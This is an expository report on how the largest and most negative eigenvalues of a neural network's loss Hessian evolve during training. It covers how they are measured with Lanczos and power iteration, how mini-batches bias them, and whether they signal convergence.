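# Extreme Hessian Eigenvalues During Neural Network Training: How They Evolve and Whether They Predict Convergence

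## The loss Hessian, its extreme eigenvalues and the meanings of convergence

The Hessian of a neural network's training loss is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss with respect to the network's weights, and it describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the strongest upward curvature in any direction, and its smallest, if negative, is the strongest downward curvature. Both change during training. Researchers track the largest because it limits how big a training step can safely be, and the smallest because its sign helps distinguish a minimum of the loss from a point that only looks like one. A less certain idea is that training has converged, or soon will, once the two eigenvalues stop changing. Whether that is right depends on what drives the eigenvalues and on what "converged" means, since people use the word in at least five ways.

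### From the loss to its curvature

Suppose a network has M weights, which together form a vector w, and turns an input xᵢ into an output f(w, xᵢ), where the right answer is yᵢ. A loss function ℓ scores the mismatch on one example. The training loss is the average over all N training examples:

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(w, xᵢ), yᵢ)

Image classifiers mostly use either squared error or cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient ∇L(w) collects the M first derivatives and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way:

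w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

The learning rate η scales the step. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient on the whole training set at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which people use in practice, estimates it from a small random batch of examples.

The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian H gives the rate at which the slope changes. Along a direction u of length one, the second derivative of the loss, or curvature, is uᵀHu, so a short step of length s changes the loss by about s(∇L·u) + ½s²(uᵀHu). If u is an eigenvector of H, then Hu = λu and the curvature along u is the eigenvalue λ. Because H is symmetric, it has M eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and the curvature in any other direction is a weighted average of their eigenvalues. The curvature in every direction therefore lies between the smallest eigenvalue, λmin, and the largest,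 λmax, which is also called the "sharpness".

The phrase "smallest eigenvalue" can mean two things. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) analyses a bowl-shaped loss whose eigenvalues are all positive, so the smallest is the one closest to zero. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses λmin for the most negative eigenvalue. If a Hessian has eigenvalues 20, 0.001 and −0.3, the smallest would be 0.001 in Goh's usage and −0.3 in the other. The eigenvalue near zero determines how slowly training moves along flat directions, while the negative one shows that the loss can still decrease. In this report, λmin always means the most negative eigenvalue.

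### Where negative curvature comes from

Take a network with a single output and one training example. The chain rule gives ∇ℓ = ℓ′(f)∇f. Differentiating that product once more, and averaging over examples, gives the split that Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, used to explain the spectra they measured:

H = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ″ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ ∇²fᵢ

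The first sum, the Gauss–Newton term, comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs. It would be the whole Hessian if the network were linear in its weights. The second sum, the residual term, comes from the curvature of the network's output as a function of its weights, and it weights each example by ℓ′, the slope of its loss with respect to the output. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh et al., 2021) gives the same formula for networks with several outputs, with a matrix in place of ℓ″ and one residual piece per output.

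The curvature of the Gauss–Newton term along any direction u is (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ″(∇fᵢ·u)², a sum of squares weighted by ℓᵢ″. A convex loss has ℓᵢ″ ≥ 0, so this sum cannot be negative, and any negative eigenvalue of H must come from the residual term. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex, as *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024) notes.

A network with two weights illustrates this. Let f = w₁w₂, let the target be 1, and let the loss be ½(f − 1)². The residual term is (f − 1) times the matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are plus and minus the error. (*Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) finds the same symmetry about zero in the residual term of the model it analyses.) At w = (0, 0), the gradient and the Gauss–Newton term are both zero, so the Hessian's eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Gradient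 descent started exactly there would never move, even though raising both weights together lowers the loss. At w = (1, 1), the error is zero, the residual term vanishes, and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount, which leaves their product unchanged to first order.

Under squared error the weights ℓ′ are the errors themselves, so the residual term fades as the fit improves. Near a perfect fit the Gauss–Newton term is essentially the whole Hessian, as *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) points out. A minimum need not fit the data this well, because the gradients of the individual examples can cancel on average without each being zero. To drop the residual term at a general minimum, Sagun and colleagues had to assume that ℓ′ and ∇²f are uncorrelated.

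Many researchers calculate only the Gauss–Newton term, because it takes less compute and has a simpler spectrum. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses it to look for flat directions, which must lie at the bottom of the spectrum because the term has no negative eigenvalues. But as *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) notes, this term "cannot represent negative curvature", so a published smallest eigenvalue of zero may reflect the choice of matrix rather than the network. The term also has low rank. For a network with one output, M weights and N training examples, it is a sum of N rank-one matrices, so if M > N, at least M − N of its eigenvalues are exactly zero. Under squared error, the nonzero eigenvalues equal, up to a constant factor, those of the neural tangent kernel matrix, a much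 smaller matrix that holds the inner products between the output gradients of every pair of training examples.

### Step size, stability and the condition number

The effect of the eigenvalues on training is easiest to work out for a quadratic loss. For example, the loss L = ½(20a² + 0.1b²), with two weights a and b, is a valley with steep walls and an almost level floor. Its minimum is at a = b = 0, its Hessian has eigenvalues 20 and 0.1, and its gradient is (20a, 0.1b). One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a by 1 − 20η and b by 1 − 0.1η, so neither weight affects the other.

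| Learning rate | Factor per step, stiff direction (20) | Steps to shrink a hundredfold | Factor per step, flat direction (0.1) | Steps to shrink a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | −0.8 | about 21 | 0.991 | about 509 |
| 0.10 | −1 | never | 0.990 | about 458 |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | never; grows hundredfold in about 25 | 0.989 | about 416 |

The minus signs mean that *a* jumps across the valley at every step. With a step size of 0.09, it lands a little lower on the opposite wall each time. With 0.1 it always lands at the same height, and with 0.11 it lands higher each time. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) illustrate the same behaviour for eigenvalues 20 and 1 in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*.

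Nothing here depends on the particular numbers. On any quadratic, gradient descent multiplies the error along each eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, and the error shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires 0 < ηλ < 2. Among positive eigenvalues the largest breaks the condition first, so the stability limit is

η < 2/λmax

With learning rate η, gradient descent is stable for curvature up to 2/η. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, raises the maximum stable learning rate from 2/λmax to (2 + 2β)/λmax, where λmax is the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

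The stiff direction thus caps the learning rate, which slows progress along the flat direction. The size of the slowdown depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest positive eigenvalue, called the condition number κ, which is 200 here. Goh shows that the best fixed learning rate is 2 divided by the sum of the two eigenvalues, and that the slowest-shrinking error is then multiplied by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) at each step. In the example, this rate is 0.0995 and a hundredfold reduction takes about 461 steps, less than 10% below the earlier 509.

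For a negative eigenvalue, the factor is 1 + η|λ|, which exceeds one at every positive learning rate, so the error along that direction always grows. Cai and colleagues stress that a smaller rate only slows the escape. With an eigenvalue of −0.1 and a rate of 0.09, the error doubles about every 77 steps. On a real loss this growth is not a serious problem, because moving away along such a direction reduces the loss.

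The quadratic also shows that stable eigenvalues need not signal convergence. Its Hessian is constant, so the eigenvalues stay at 20 and 0.1 throughout training, both at a learning rate of 0.09, where training converges, and at 0.11, where it diverges. If stable eigenvalues predict anything in neural networks, the reason must lie in how their losses differ from a quadratic. These losses are far from quadratic because the Hessian changes as the weights move, so 2/λmax is only a test of the local approximation. In full-batch training, the sharpness often rises to about 2/η and hovers there while the loss continues to fall, a regime called the edge of stability.

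### What it means for training to converge

Five different events go by the name of convergence:

- The training loss reaches a plateau, changing by less than some tolerance over a stated number of steps.
- The gradient comes close to zero. Theorists call a point where its norm is below ε an ε-stationary point.
- The weights come to rest.
- The weights reach a true local minimum, where no nearby point has a lower loss. A zero gradient with all eigenvalues positive guarantees this; a zero gradient with a negative λmin makes the point a strict saddle, in the terminology of *WinQ* (2026).
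- Accuracy on held-out test examples becomes steady.

If the weights stop changing under full-batch gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, the gradient must be zero, because each step is η times the gradient. The loss and test accuracy are then steady too. If the learning rate decays towards zero, the weights can stop while the gradient is still nonzero, because the steps have become tiny. Most of the converse inferences also fail, and not only in contrived cases.

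In the quadratic valley, the loss can appear to converge before the weights do. If both weights start at 1 and the learning rate is 0.09, the loss falls from 10.05 to about 0.035 after 21 steps and appears to have converged on an ordinary plot. But the weight in the flat direction is still at 0.83, and its optimal value is 0.

In a large image classifier, the loss can level off while the gradient never shrinks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained ResNet-101, a 101-layer network, on the ImageNet photo collection, cutting the learning rate tenfold every 30 passes through the data. Between cuts the loss flattened out, but the norm of the full gradient stayed roughly constant. To check whether they had stopped too early, they also trained at a constant rate of 0.01 for 300 passes. They saw no clear progress after about the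 fiftieth, and the gradient still had not fallen. They illustrate a possible mechanism with the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, whose curvature never exceeds 100, so the stability limit on the learning rate is 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent settles at a point with zero gradient. At 0.04 it keeps moving among a few points, so its loss averaged over time is constant but its gradient never vanishes. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) makes the related point that gradient descent cannot settle at a stationary point too sharp for its step size, but can still lower the loss in the long run.

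Whether the gradient vanishes depends on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that it can go to zero on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, similarly reports that mini-batch gradients often end near zero on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but that the gradient norm drifted upward throughout his ResNet-50 runs on ImageNet. His explanation is that newer problems combine noisy labels with fewer passes over the data, so we should not expect the gradient to vanish even near a minimum. A small gradient is a reasonable test of convergence only for a network that can fit every training image.

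Cross-entropy produces the opposite mismatch, in which the loss and the gradient go to zero but the weights keep growing. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for logistic regression, a linear classifier, when some boundary separates the two classes perfectly. Larger weights always make the correct answers more confident, so no finite set of weights has zero gradient. The loss falls like 1/t while the weights grow like log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss drops roughly a thousandfold and the norm of the weight vector about doubles. The vector's direction does converge, but very slowly, and the classifier keeps improving as it does. Deep networks show the same drift. *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path* (2019) reports weight norms on CIFAR-10 that keep growing logarithmically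 after the training loss is almost zero.

A near-zero gradient can also mean that training has failed. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 images, using a search procedure that picks very large steps. In some runs with squared error, the sharpness dropped within 100 steps to exactly 2/K, where K is the number of classes, and stayed there. It could not go lower because the biases of the last layer alone contribute curvature of 2/K. While the sharpness held steady, gradients in the inner layers fell to around 0.0001 and accuracy was no better than guessing. The Hessian had eigenvalues of both signs, so these points were saddles.

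Successful runs do not clearly end at minima either. Sagun and colleagues kept running SGD long after the loss had stopped falling meaningfully. The gradient was small but not zero to machine precision, and some eigenvalues were still negative, though much smaller in magnitude than the large positive ones.

Test accuracy and training loss can improve at different times. In grokking, a network fits its training data almost perfectly but performs badly on new data, then abruptly improves on the new data, sometimes thousands of steps after the training loss has flattened, as *ILDR* (2026) describes. Researchers first saw this in small transformers learning modular arithmetic. Grokking is an extreme case, since the test curve usually follows the training curve closely in large-scale training, as *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out.

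## How the extreme eigenvalues are measured

Plotting λmax or λmin over a training run requires repeated measurements of a Hessian too large to store. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so its size grows with the square of the number of weights. *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* (Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol, 2019) studied a modest image classifier with 3.3 million weights, whose Hessian would have taken about 20 terabytes to store. Computing every eigenvalue is even less feasible, because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of weights. Researchers therefore use methods that need only the Hessian's product with a vector, so they never have to build the matrix.

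### Hessian-vector products

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v:

Hv = lim(ε→0) [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w)]/ε = ∇(∇L(w)·v)

The Hessian-vector product Hv can be computed exactly by holding v fixed and taking the gradient of ∇L(w)·v with respect to the weights. This dot product is a single number that depends on the weights, so software can differentiate it just as it differentiates the loss. For example, the loss ½(20a² + 0.1b²) has gradient (20a, 0.1b). If v = (1, 1), the dot product is 20a + 0.1b, and its gradient is (20, 0.1), which equals Hv.

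In theory, a Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as two gradients. In a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, it took two to three times as long as a gradient in the JAX library for a ResNet image classifier and two transformers. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long as a gradient for the transformers. The Hessian of the full dataset is the average of the Hessians of its batches, so the product can be computed one batch at a time and memory is not an obstacle, but each product requires a full pass through the data.

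### Power iteration and Lanczos iteration

Power iteration starts from a random vector v, multiplies it by H, rescales it to length one and repeats. Suppose H has eigenvalues 20, 10 and −0.3, and many close to zero. Each multiplication scales v's component along each eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue, so the component for 10 halves relative to the component for 20. After seven steps, the ratio between them has fallen more than a hundredfold, and vᵀHv is close to 20.

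This finds the eigenvalue of greatest magnitude, which here is positive. To find the eigenvalue −0.3, one can run the same procedure on H − 20I, where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors stay the same and every eigenvalue drops by 20, so 20 becomes 0, the many eigenvalues near zero move to about −20, and −0.3 becomes −20.3. The procedure now finds −20.3, which has the greatest magnitude, and adding 20 gives λmin. Convergence is slow because the unwanted components near −20 shrink by a factor of only 20/20.3 per step, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 309 steps.

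Power iteration discards every vector except the latest. Lanczos iteration keeps them all and gets much more out of the same number of products:

1. Take a random vector v₁ of length one.
2. Multiply the latest vector vⱼ by H and record αⱼ = vⱼ·Hvⱼ.
3. Subtract from Hvⱼ its components along all the vectors so far. Record the length of the remainder as βⱼ, and rescale the remainder to length one to get the next vector.
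4. After m rounds, build a small m × m matrix T with the α values on its diagonal and the β values on either side of it, and compute its eigenvalues directly.

The eigenvalues of T, known as Ritz values, approximate those of H. T describes the curvature of the loss within the space that the m vectors span, so its largest eigenvalue cannot exceed λmax and its smallest cannot be lower than λmin. If a researcher stops too early, the estimate of λmax will be too low and the estimate of λmin too high.

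*Deep Curvature Suite* (Granziol, Wan and Garipov, 2019) compares the textbook error bounds for power iteration and Lanczos. If λmax is 10% larger than the next eigenvalue, the part of the bound that shrinks with each step is 0.027 for power iteration and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for Lanczos after 20 steps. If it is 1% larger, the figures are 0.69 and 0.002.

They also prove that shifting the matrix does not help Lanczos. Subtracting a multiple of the identity leaves the space of vectors that Lanczos searches unchanged and moves every Ritz value by the same amount, so a second run on the shifted matrix adds no information. A single run approaches both ends of the spectrum, although not equally fast. Alain and colleagues, using a standard library solver, found that computing the 20 largest eigenvalues took much less computation than computing the three most negative, which were far smaller in magnitude.

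Granziol and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16, a convolutional network with 15.3 million weights, after training it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With 100 iterations, they got a largest eigenvalue of 6.8885 and a smallest of −0.0455. A different random starting vector gave 6.8891 and −0.0456. Each iteration took about 28 seconds on one graphics card, so each point on a plot of these eigenvalues during training would take about 47 minutes.

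### Estimating the whole spectrum

Lanczos also gives an estimate of how all the eigenvalues of H are distributed. A random starting vector v₁ has, on average, an equal share of its squared length along each eigenvector of H. The squared first entry of each eigenvector of T is the share of v₁'s squared length assigned to the corresponding Ritz value, so it estimates the fraction of H's eigenvalues near that value. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature places a narrow bell curve at each Ritz value, weights it by this fraction, adds the curves, and averages the result over several random starting vectors.

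Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, used 90 iterations, ten random vectors and bell curves of variance 10⁻⁵, always on the full dataset. They checked the method on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough to compute every eigenvalue. The area between the estimated and exact curves was about 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve. The method is slow on large networks. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the computation for one of the ten random vectors took about half as long as training the network. Granziol and colleagues argue that one vector is enough, because in a matrix this large the random variation mostly averages out within a single vector.

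Lanczos estimates eigenvalues accurately at the ends of the spectrum but poorly near zero. Every vector it can reach in m rounds has the form p(H)v₁, where p is a polynomial of degree below m. Applying p(H) multiplies the component of v₁ along each eigenvector by p(λ), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Isolating an eigenvalue therefore requires a polynomial that is large there and small at all the others. This is easy for an outlier, because polynomials grow quickly outside the interval where they are small. But millions of eigenvalues are packed around zero, and a polynomial that isolated one of them would have to change abruptly between almost identical points. That would take a very high degree, so a single Ritz value ends up representing the whole cluster.

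In the VGG-16 network, about 37% of the estimated spectrum lay below zero, but without one Ritz value at −0.0003 the share was 0.05%. The measurement cannot distinguish a network in which a third of the eigenvalues are very slightly negative from one in which those eigenvalues are zero. Ghorbani and colleagues' bell curves, with a standard deviation of about 0.003, would hide the difference too. Counts of negative eigenvalues, and condition numbers based on the smallest positive eigenvalue, are therefore much less reliable than λmax. λmin is reliable when it lies far from the bulk of the spectrum.

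### Why mini-batches exaggerate the extremes

Computing every Hessian-vector product over the full dataset is slow, so many researchers measure the Hessian on a single batch. Each entry of the batch Hessian is correct on average, but its extreme eigenvalues tend to be too extreme. Let u be the direction of greatest curvature on the full dataset. Over many random batches, the curvature along u averages λmax. But each batch has its own direction of greatest curvature, and the batch's curvature in that direction is at least as high as along u. The average of the batches' largest eigenvalues is therefore at least λmax, and by the same argument the average of their smallest is at most λmin.

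The bias can be large. Granziol (2020), in *Curvature is Key*, measured VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 after 200 passes through the data:

| Data used | λmin | λmax | 2/λmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 training images | −0.43 | 11.41 | 0.175 |
| One batch of 128 | −4.66 | 80.15 | 0.025 |

The weights are the same in both rows, but the largest eigenvalue differs by a factor of seven and the smallest by a factor of eleven. Using the batch value as the sharpness would put the learning-rate stability limit for full-batch gradient descent at a seventh of its actual value.

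Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, explain this overestimate as regression to the mean: directions chosen for being extreme on one sample are less extreme on another. They took the 100 directions of greatest curvature on a batch of 512 CIFAR-100 images, in a trained convolutional network, and measured the curvature along them on other data. The batch's own curvature was roughly ten times that of the full training set, while other batches mostly agreed with the full set. This figure compares curvatures along the batch's directions, so the batch's largest eigenvalue exceeds the full set's by a somewhat smaller factor. The bias was smaller with 2,048 images. A second, independent batch can therefore help bracket λmax with little extra compute. On average, the curvature it gives along the first batch's top direction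 is no higher than λmax, and the first batch's own largest eigenvalue is no lower.

Correcting published values is harder. Granziol models the batch Hessian as the full Hessian plus random noise, whose strength s is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. In this model, if the full Hessian's largest eigenvalue λmax exceeds s, the batch Hessian's largest eigenvalue is λmax + s²/λmax. Otherwise it is 2s. A batch value more than double λmax must therefore be 2s, which depends only on the noise. Because this noise is symmetric about zero, a largest eigenvalue of 80 should come with a smallest one near −80, but the measured smallest eigenvalue was −4.66. Granziol reports a better fit from a model in which the noise multiplies the Hessian, but batches varied widely around both models' predictions.

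In Granziol's runs, the Hessian varied more from example to example as training went on, which widens the gap between batch and full-data eigenvalues. Dividing a whole batch curve by one constant therefore does not correct it, and the curve could keep rising after the full-data sharpness had levelled off.

### Critical sharpness

For the largest networks, even a few Hessian-vector products can be impractical. Fast implementations of attention, the central operation in a transformer, often don't support second derivatives. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) avoid second derivatives by measuring the critical sharpness, λ_c = 2/η_c. Here η_c is the critical learning rate, the smallest learning rate at which a step in the update direction the optimiser has already computed raises the loss.

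The search starts from a guess and doubles or halves the learning rate until it finds one value that lowers the loss and another, twice as large, that raises it. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends still have opposite effects on the loss, until the two ends differ by less than about 6%. When the search starts from the previous step's result, it takes five or six forward passes (evaluations of the loss without gradients). In theory, a Hessian-vector product takes as much compute as about four forward passes, so 100 Lanczos iterations take as much as about 400 forward passes on the same data.

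For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, the critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues:

λ_c = Σᵢ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ²

Here cᵢ is the component of the gradient along the i-th eigenvector. λ_c therefore never exceeds λmax, and equals it only when the gradient points entirely along directions of greatest curvature. λ_c can also be much smaller than λmax. In the valley with eigenvalues 20 and 0.1, for example, λ_c is almost exactly 20 at *a* = *b* = 1, but about 0.87 once *a* has shrunk to 0.001 with *b* still at 1, even though the Hessian is unchanged. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier work on real networks in which the critical learning rate reached 40/λmax, so λ_c was a twentieth of λmax.

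Kalra and colleagues compared λmax with critical sharpness by training a four-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10, with a learning rate η of 0.03 and batches of 500, 5,000 and all 50,000 images. With the two smaller batch sizes, both measures rose gradually from the start. In the full-batch run, λmax climbed steadily to the stability limit of 2/η, while critical sharpness stayed almost flat and then jumped to the limit. After that, λmax tended to oscillate above the limit, while critical sharpness tended to oscillate more closely around it. Critical sharpness can therefore be used to detect when training reaches the edge of stability, but a plateau in it is not evidence that λmax has plateaued, and it gives no estimate of λmin. The method is mainly used on language models, and Kalra and colleagues applied it to models with up to 7 billion weights.

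### What to check in a published eigenvalue curve

The measured eigenvalues depend on which data the Hessian is computed on. The Hessian is exact for the training loss if it uses the whole training set, even if that is only 5,000 images. If a network trains on 50,000 images and the Hessian uses a sample of 5,000, the largest eigenvalue will be too high on average and the smallest too low. Alain and colleagues used a fixed subset of the training set. Monitoring tools often use less data. *Cockpit* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) presents a training dashboard that reports the "maximum Hessian eigenvalue" of the current mini-batch. Curves of mini-batch eigenvalues from two training runs are comparable only if the batch sizes match, and even then the bias may differ between networks.

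The number of iterations matters most for λmin. Too few iterations give an estimate that is too close to zero, which can make negative curvature seem to disappear. A careful paper reports the iteration count or a stopping tolerance, or shows that a longer run gives the same estimate. It also matters whether the loss included a penalty on large weights, because a penalty of (β/2)‖w‖² raises every eigenvalue by β, which can turn a slightly negative λmin positive.

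Finally, some curves show eigenvalues of the Hessian after the optimiser's rescaling. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so its stability depends on the rescaled matrix P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), where P is the diagonal matrix of those divisors. For Adam with its usual momentum of 0.9 and no weight decay, Kalra and colleagues' formula gives a stability limit of 38/η for this matrix's largest eigenvalue, compared with 2/η for plain gradient descent on the ordinary Hessian. An unscaled λmax from an Adam run may be far above or below either limit without indicating anything about stability.

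## The eigenvalues at random initialisation and in the first steps

Before training, the weights are random and the errors are large, so both terms of the Hessian matter. The Gauss–Newton term produces the large positive eigenvalues, and the residual term produces the negative ones. The largest and most negative eigenvalues can then change a lot within ten steps, by an amount that depends mostly on the learning rate.

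### The spectrum before training

The eigenvalues of the residual term are roughly symmetric about zero, but adding the Gauss–Newton term shifts the whole spectrum of the Hessian to the right. The symmetry is easiest to explain in networks with the ReLU activation function, which passes positive inputs through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If all the other weights stay fixed, the output of a plain ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of any single weight, so its second derivative with respect to that weight is zero. The residual term therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues add up to zero. With one hidden layer the symmetry is exact, because the second derivatives link only weights in different layers. Flipping the sign of one layer's part of an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ then gives an eigenvector with eigenvalue −λ.

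Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, found an almost perfectly symmetric residual spectrum in VGG11, a convolutional network with 28 million weights. But that measurement used a trained network and test images.

*The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) includes a simple model that illustrates the sizes of the largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues. It has one input fixed at 1, n hidden units with no activation function, and one output f = u·v/√n, where u and v are vectors of n random weights with variance one. The target is 0 and the loss is ½f². The Gauss–Newton term has a single nonzero eigenvalue, (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, which is close to 2 when n is large. The residual term has eigenvalues f/√n and −f/√n. With 10,000 hidden units and an initial output of 1, λmax is about 2 and λmin is −0.01. As the network in this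 model gets wider, λmin approaches zero while λmax stays near 2.

Nearly all the other eigenvalues lie close to zero. Arjevani (2026) proves this in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* for a ReLU network with three weight matrices, d inputs, two hidden layers of width h, two classes and cross-entropy loss. The initial biases are zero and the weights are Gaussian, with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron (Kaiming or He initialisation). At most (d + 5)h eigenvalues can be negative. For h = 1,000 and d = 2, that is 7,000 out of about a million. If the inputs come from two Gaussian clusters of unit variance centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), at least 91% of the eigenvalues also lie between 0 and 0.1, with a probability of at least 90%.

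The proof uses a symmetry in the sense of a change of coordinates that leaves the Hessian unchanged, not a symmetry of the eigenvalues about zero. Renumbering the hidden neurons does not alter the probability of any random draw of the weights, so it leaves the Hessian averaged over all draws unchanged. One eigenvalue of the averaged Hessian must therefore repeat at least (h − 1)² times, and Arjevani shows that it is at most of order 1/h. Its eigenvectors in these directions change only the middle weight matrix, where the residual term contributes no curvature of its own. The Hessian for a single random draw lacks the exact symmetry, but most of its eigenvalues are still near zero.

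### Why a few eigenvalues separate from the bulk

In image classifiers, a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, often about as many as there are classes. Sagun and colleagues noticed this in networks with thousands of weights. Papyan later found the same pattern in VGG11 on four standard image datasets and computed the spectrum of each Hessian term separately. The Gauss–Newton term had outliers at about the same positions as the full Hessian. The residual term had no outliers and contributed most of the bulk.

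The link with the number of classes comes from averaging. Under cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton term is

G = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c p_{i,c} g_{i,c} g_{i,c}ᵀ

where p_{i,c} is the probability that the network gives to class c for example i, and g_{i,c} is the gradient that the example's loss would have if c were its label. When vectors g scatter around a mean m, the average of ggᵀ is mmᵀ plus their covariance. The first part has one nonzero eigenvalue, ‖m‖², while the second spreads over as many directions as the scatter does. For example, if m has length 1 and the scatter has a total variance of 1 spread evenly over 1,000 directions, the result is one eigenvalue near 1 and a bulk at 0.001.

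For each true class, Papyan averaged the gradients that its examples would have under the wrong labels, weighting each gradient by its label's probability. With C classes, this gives C mean vectors and so at most C large eigenvalues. Subtracting the mean vectors' contribution from G removed the outliers in a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, which is good evidence that the class means cause them.

The same measurements are evidence against the assumption that Sagun and colleagues used to justify dropping the residual term. The residual term was never negligible compared with the Gauss–Newton term, and late in some runs it was large enough to make the Gauss–Newton term negligible by comparison.

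Depth, as well as classes, can split the spectrum. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, study networks of L weight matrices with no activation functions, trained with squared error. Their data are perfectly balanced, in that the inputs vary equally in every direction and the target is a linear map whose r nonzero singular values are all equal. Late in training, the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues still form two groups, and those in the upper group are about L times as large as those in the lower group.

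The factor L arises because some changes to the network's overall input–output map can come from any of the L layers' weight matrices, so their curvature is the sum of L equal contributions. Changes that can come only from the first matrix or only from the last have a single contribution. Simulations with two to seven layers closely matched the predicted ratio.

The result shows that a split can occur without unbalanced data, but it is weaker evidence about real classifiers. The upper group has r² members, so a target of rank 10 gives 100 large eigenvalues instead of 10, and a sevenfold gap at seven layers is modest. The proof also requires specially matched initial weight matrices and an almost perfect fit, so it does not describe the spectrum at random initialisation.

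Arjevani raises a different objection to class counting. In a regression problem with a single output and d Gaussian inputs, the number of outliers grows in proportion to d, even though there are no classes. Arjevani proposes instead to start from a slightly simplified version of the problem, in which symmetry forces eigenvalues to coincide, and then see how they separate when the simplification is removed.

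For example, the centres of the two Gaussian clusters above lie on the diagonal, so swapping the two input coordinates leaves the data distribution unchanged. At certain optimal weights, this swap and similar ones also leave the Hessian unchanged. In a network without biases in its last layer, these symmetries make the nonzero eigenvalues form three pairs, with equal values within each pair. Restoring the biases splits two of the pairs, and the largest pair becomes two separate outliers, as Sagun and colleagues had observed. With k clusters, an eigenvalue repeated k − 1 times splits into k − 1 outliers when the cluster centres move from a regular arrangement to random positions.

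So it is mainly the architecture and the data that break these symmetries. Training breaks them only when optimisation settles at weights with less symmetry than the problem, which Arjevani calls the spontaneous case. The detailed proofs cover small networks on synthetic data, though a network trained on MNIST shows a similar pattern. For large image classifiers, Papyan's class means remain the more direct explanation, because removing them removes the outliers.

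### A bound on the largest eigenvalue

In the model of Lewkowycz and colleagues, λmax stays near 2 at any large width because the factor 1/√n in the output compensates for the extra units. Ordinary networks have no such factor, and their initial sharpness can grow with size. Iyer, Hanin and Rolnick (2023), in *Maximal Initial Learning Rates in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that the average of λmax over random initialisations is at most a constant times depth × width. They assume:

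- a fully connected ReLU network with one output, no biases and hidden layers of similar width
- Kaiming initialisation
- squared error on inputs of a fixed length
- a width that is large for the given depth, because the bound has a correction that shrinks as 1/width.

Iyer and colleagues bound the eigenvalues without computing them. The squared eigenvalues add up to the sum of the Hessian's squared entries. The average of this sum, which they calculate layer by layer, grows as (depth × width)². No squared eigenvalue can exceed the sum, so λmax grows at most as depth × width, and the same limit applies to the magnitude of λmin. The true values may grow more slowly, and they depend heavily on the initialisation. Under LeCun initialisation, which uses smaller weights, the bound shrinks by a further factor of 2^(L/2), where L is the depth. For ten layers, this factor is 32.

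If λmax grew in proportion to depth × width, and 2/λmax at initialisation capped the learning rate, then doubling depth × width would halve the largest usable rate. Iyer and colleagues measured this rate as the largest constant learning rate at which SGD could match a linear classifier's validation accuracy (34% on CIFAR-10 and 92.5% on MNIST) within ten passes through the data. They tested networks of 5 to 30 layers, each with 25 random initialisations.

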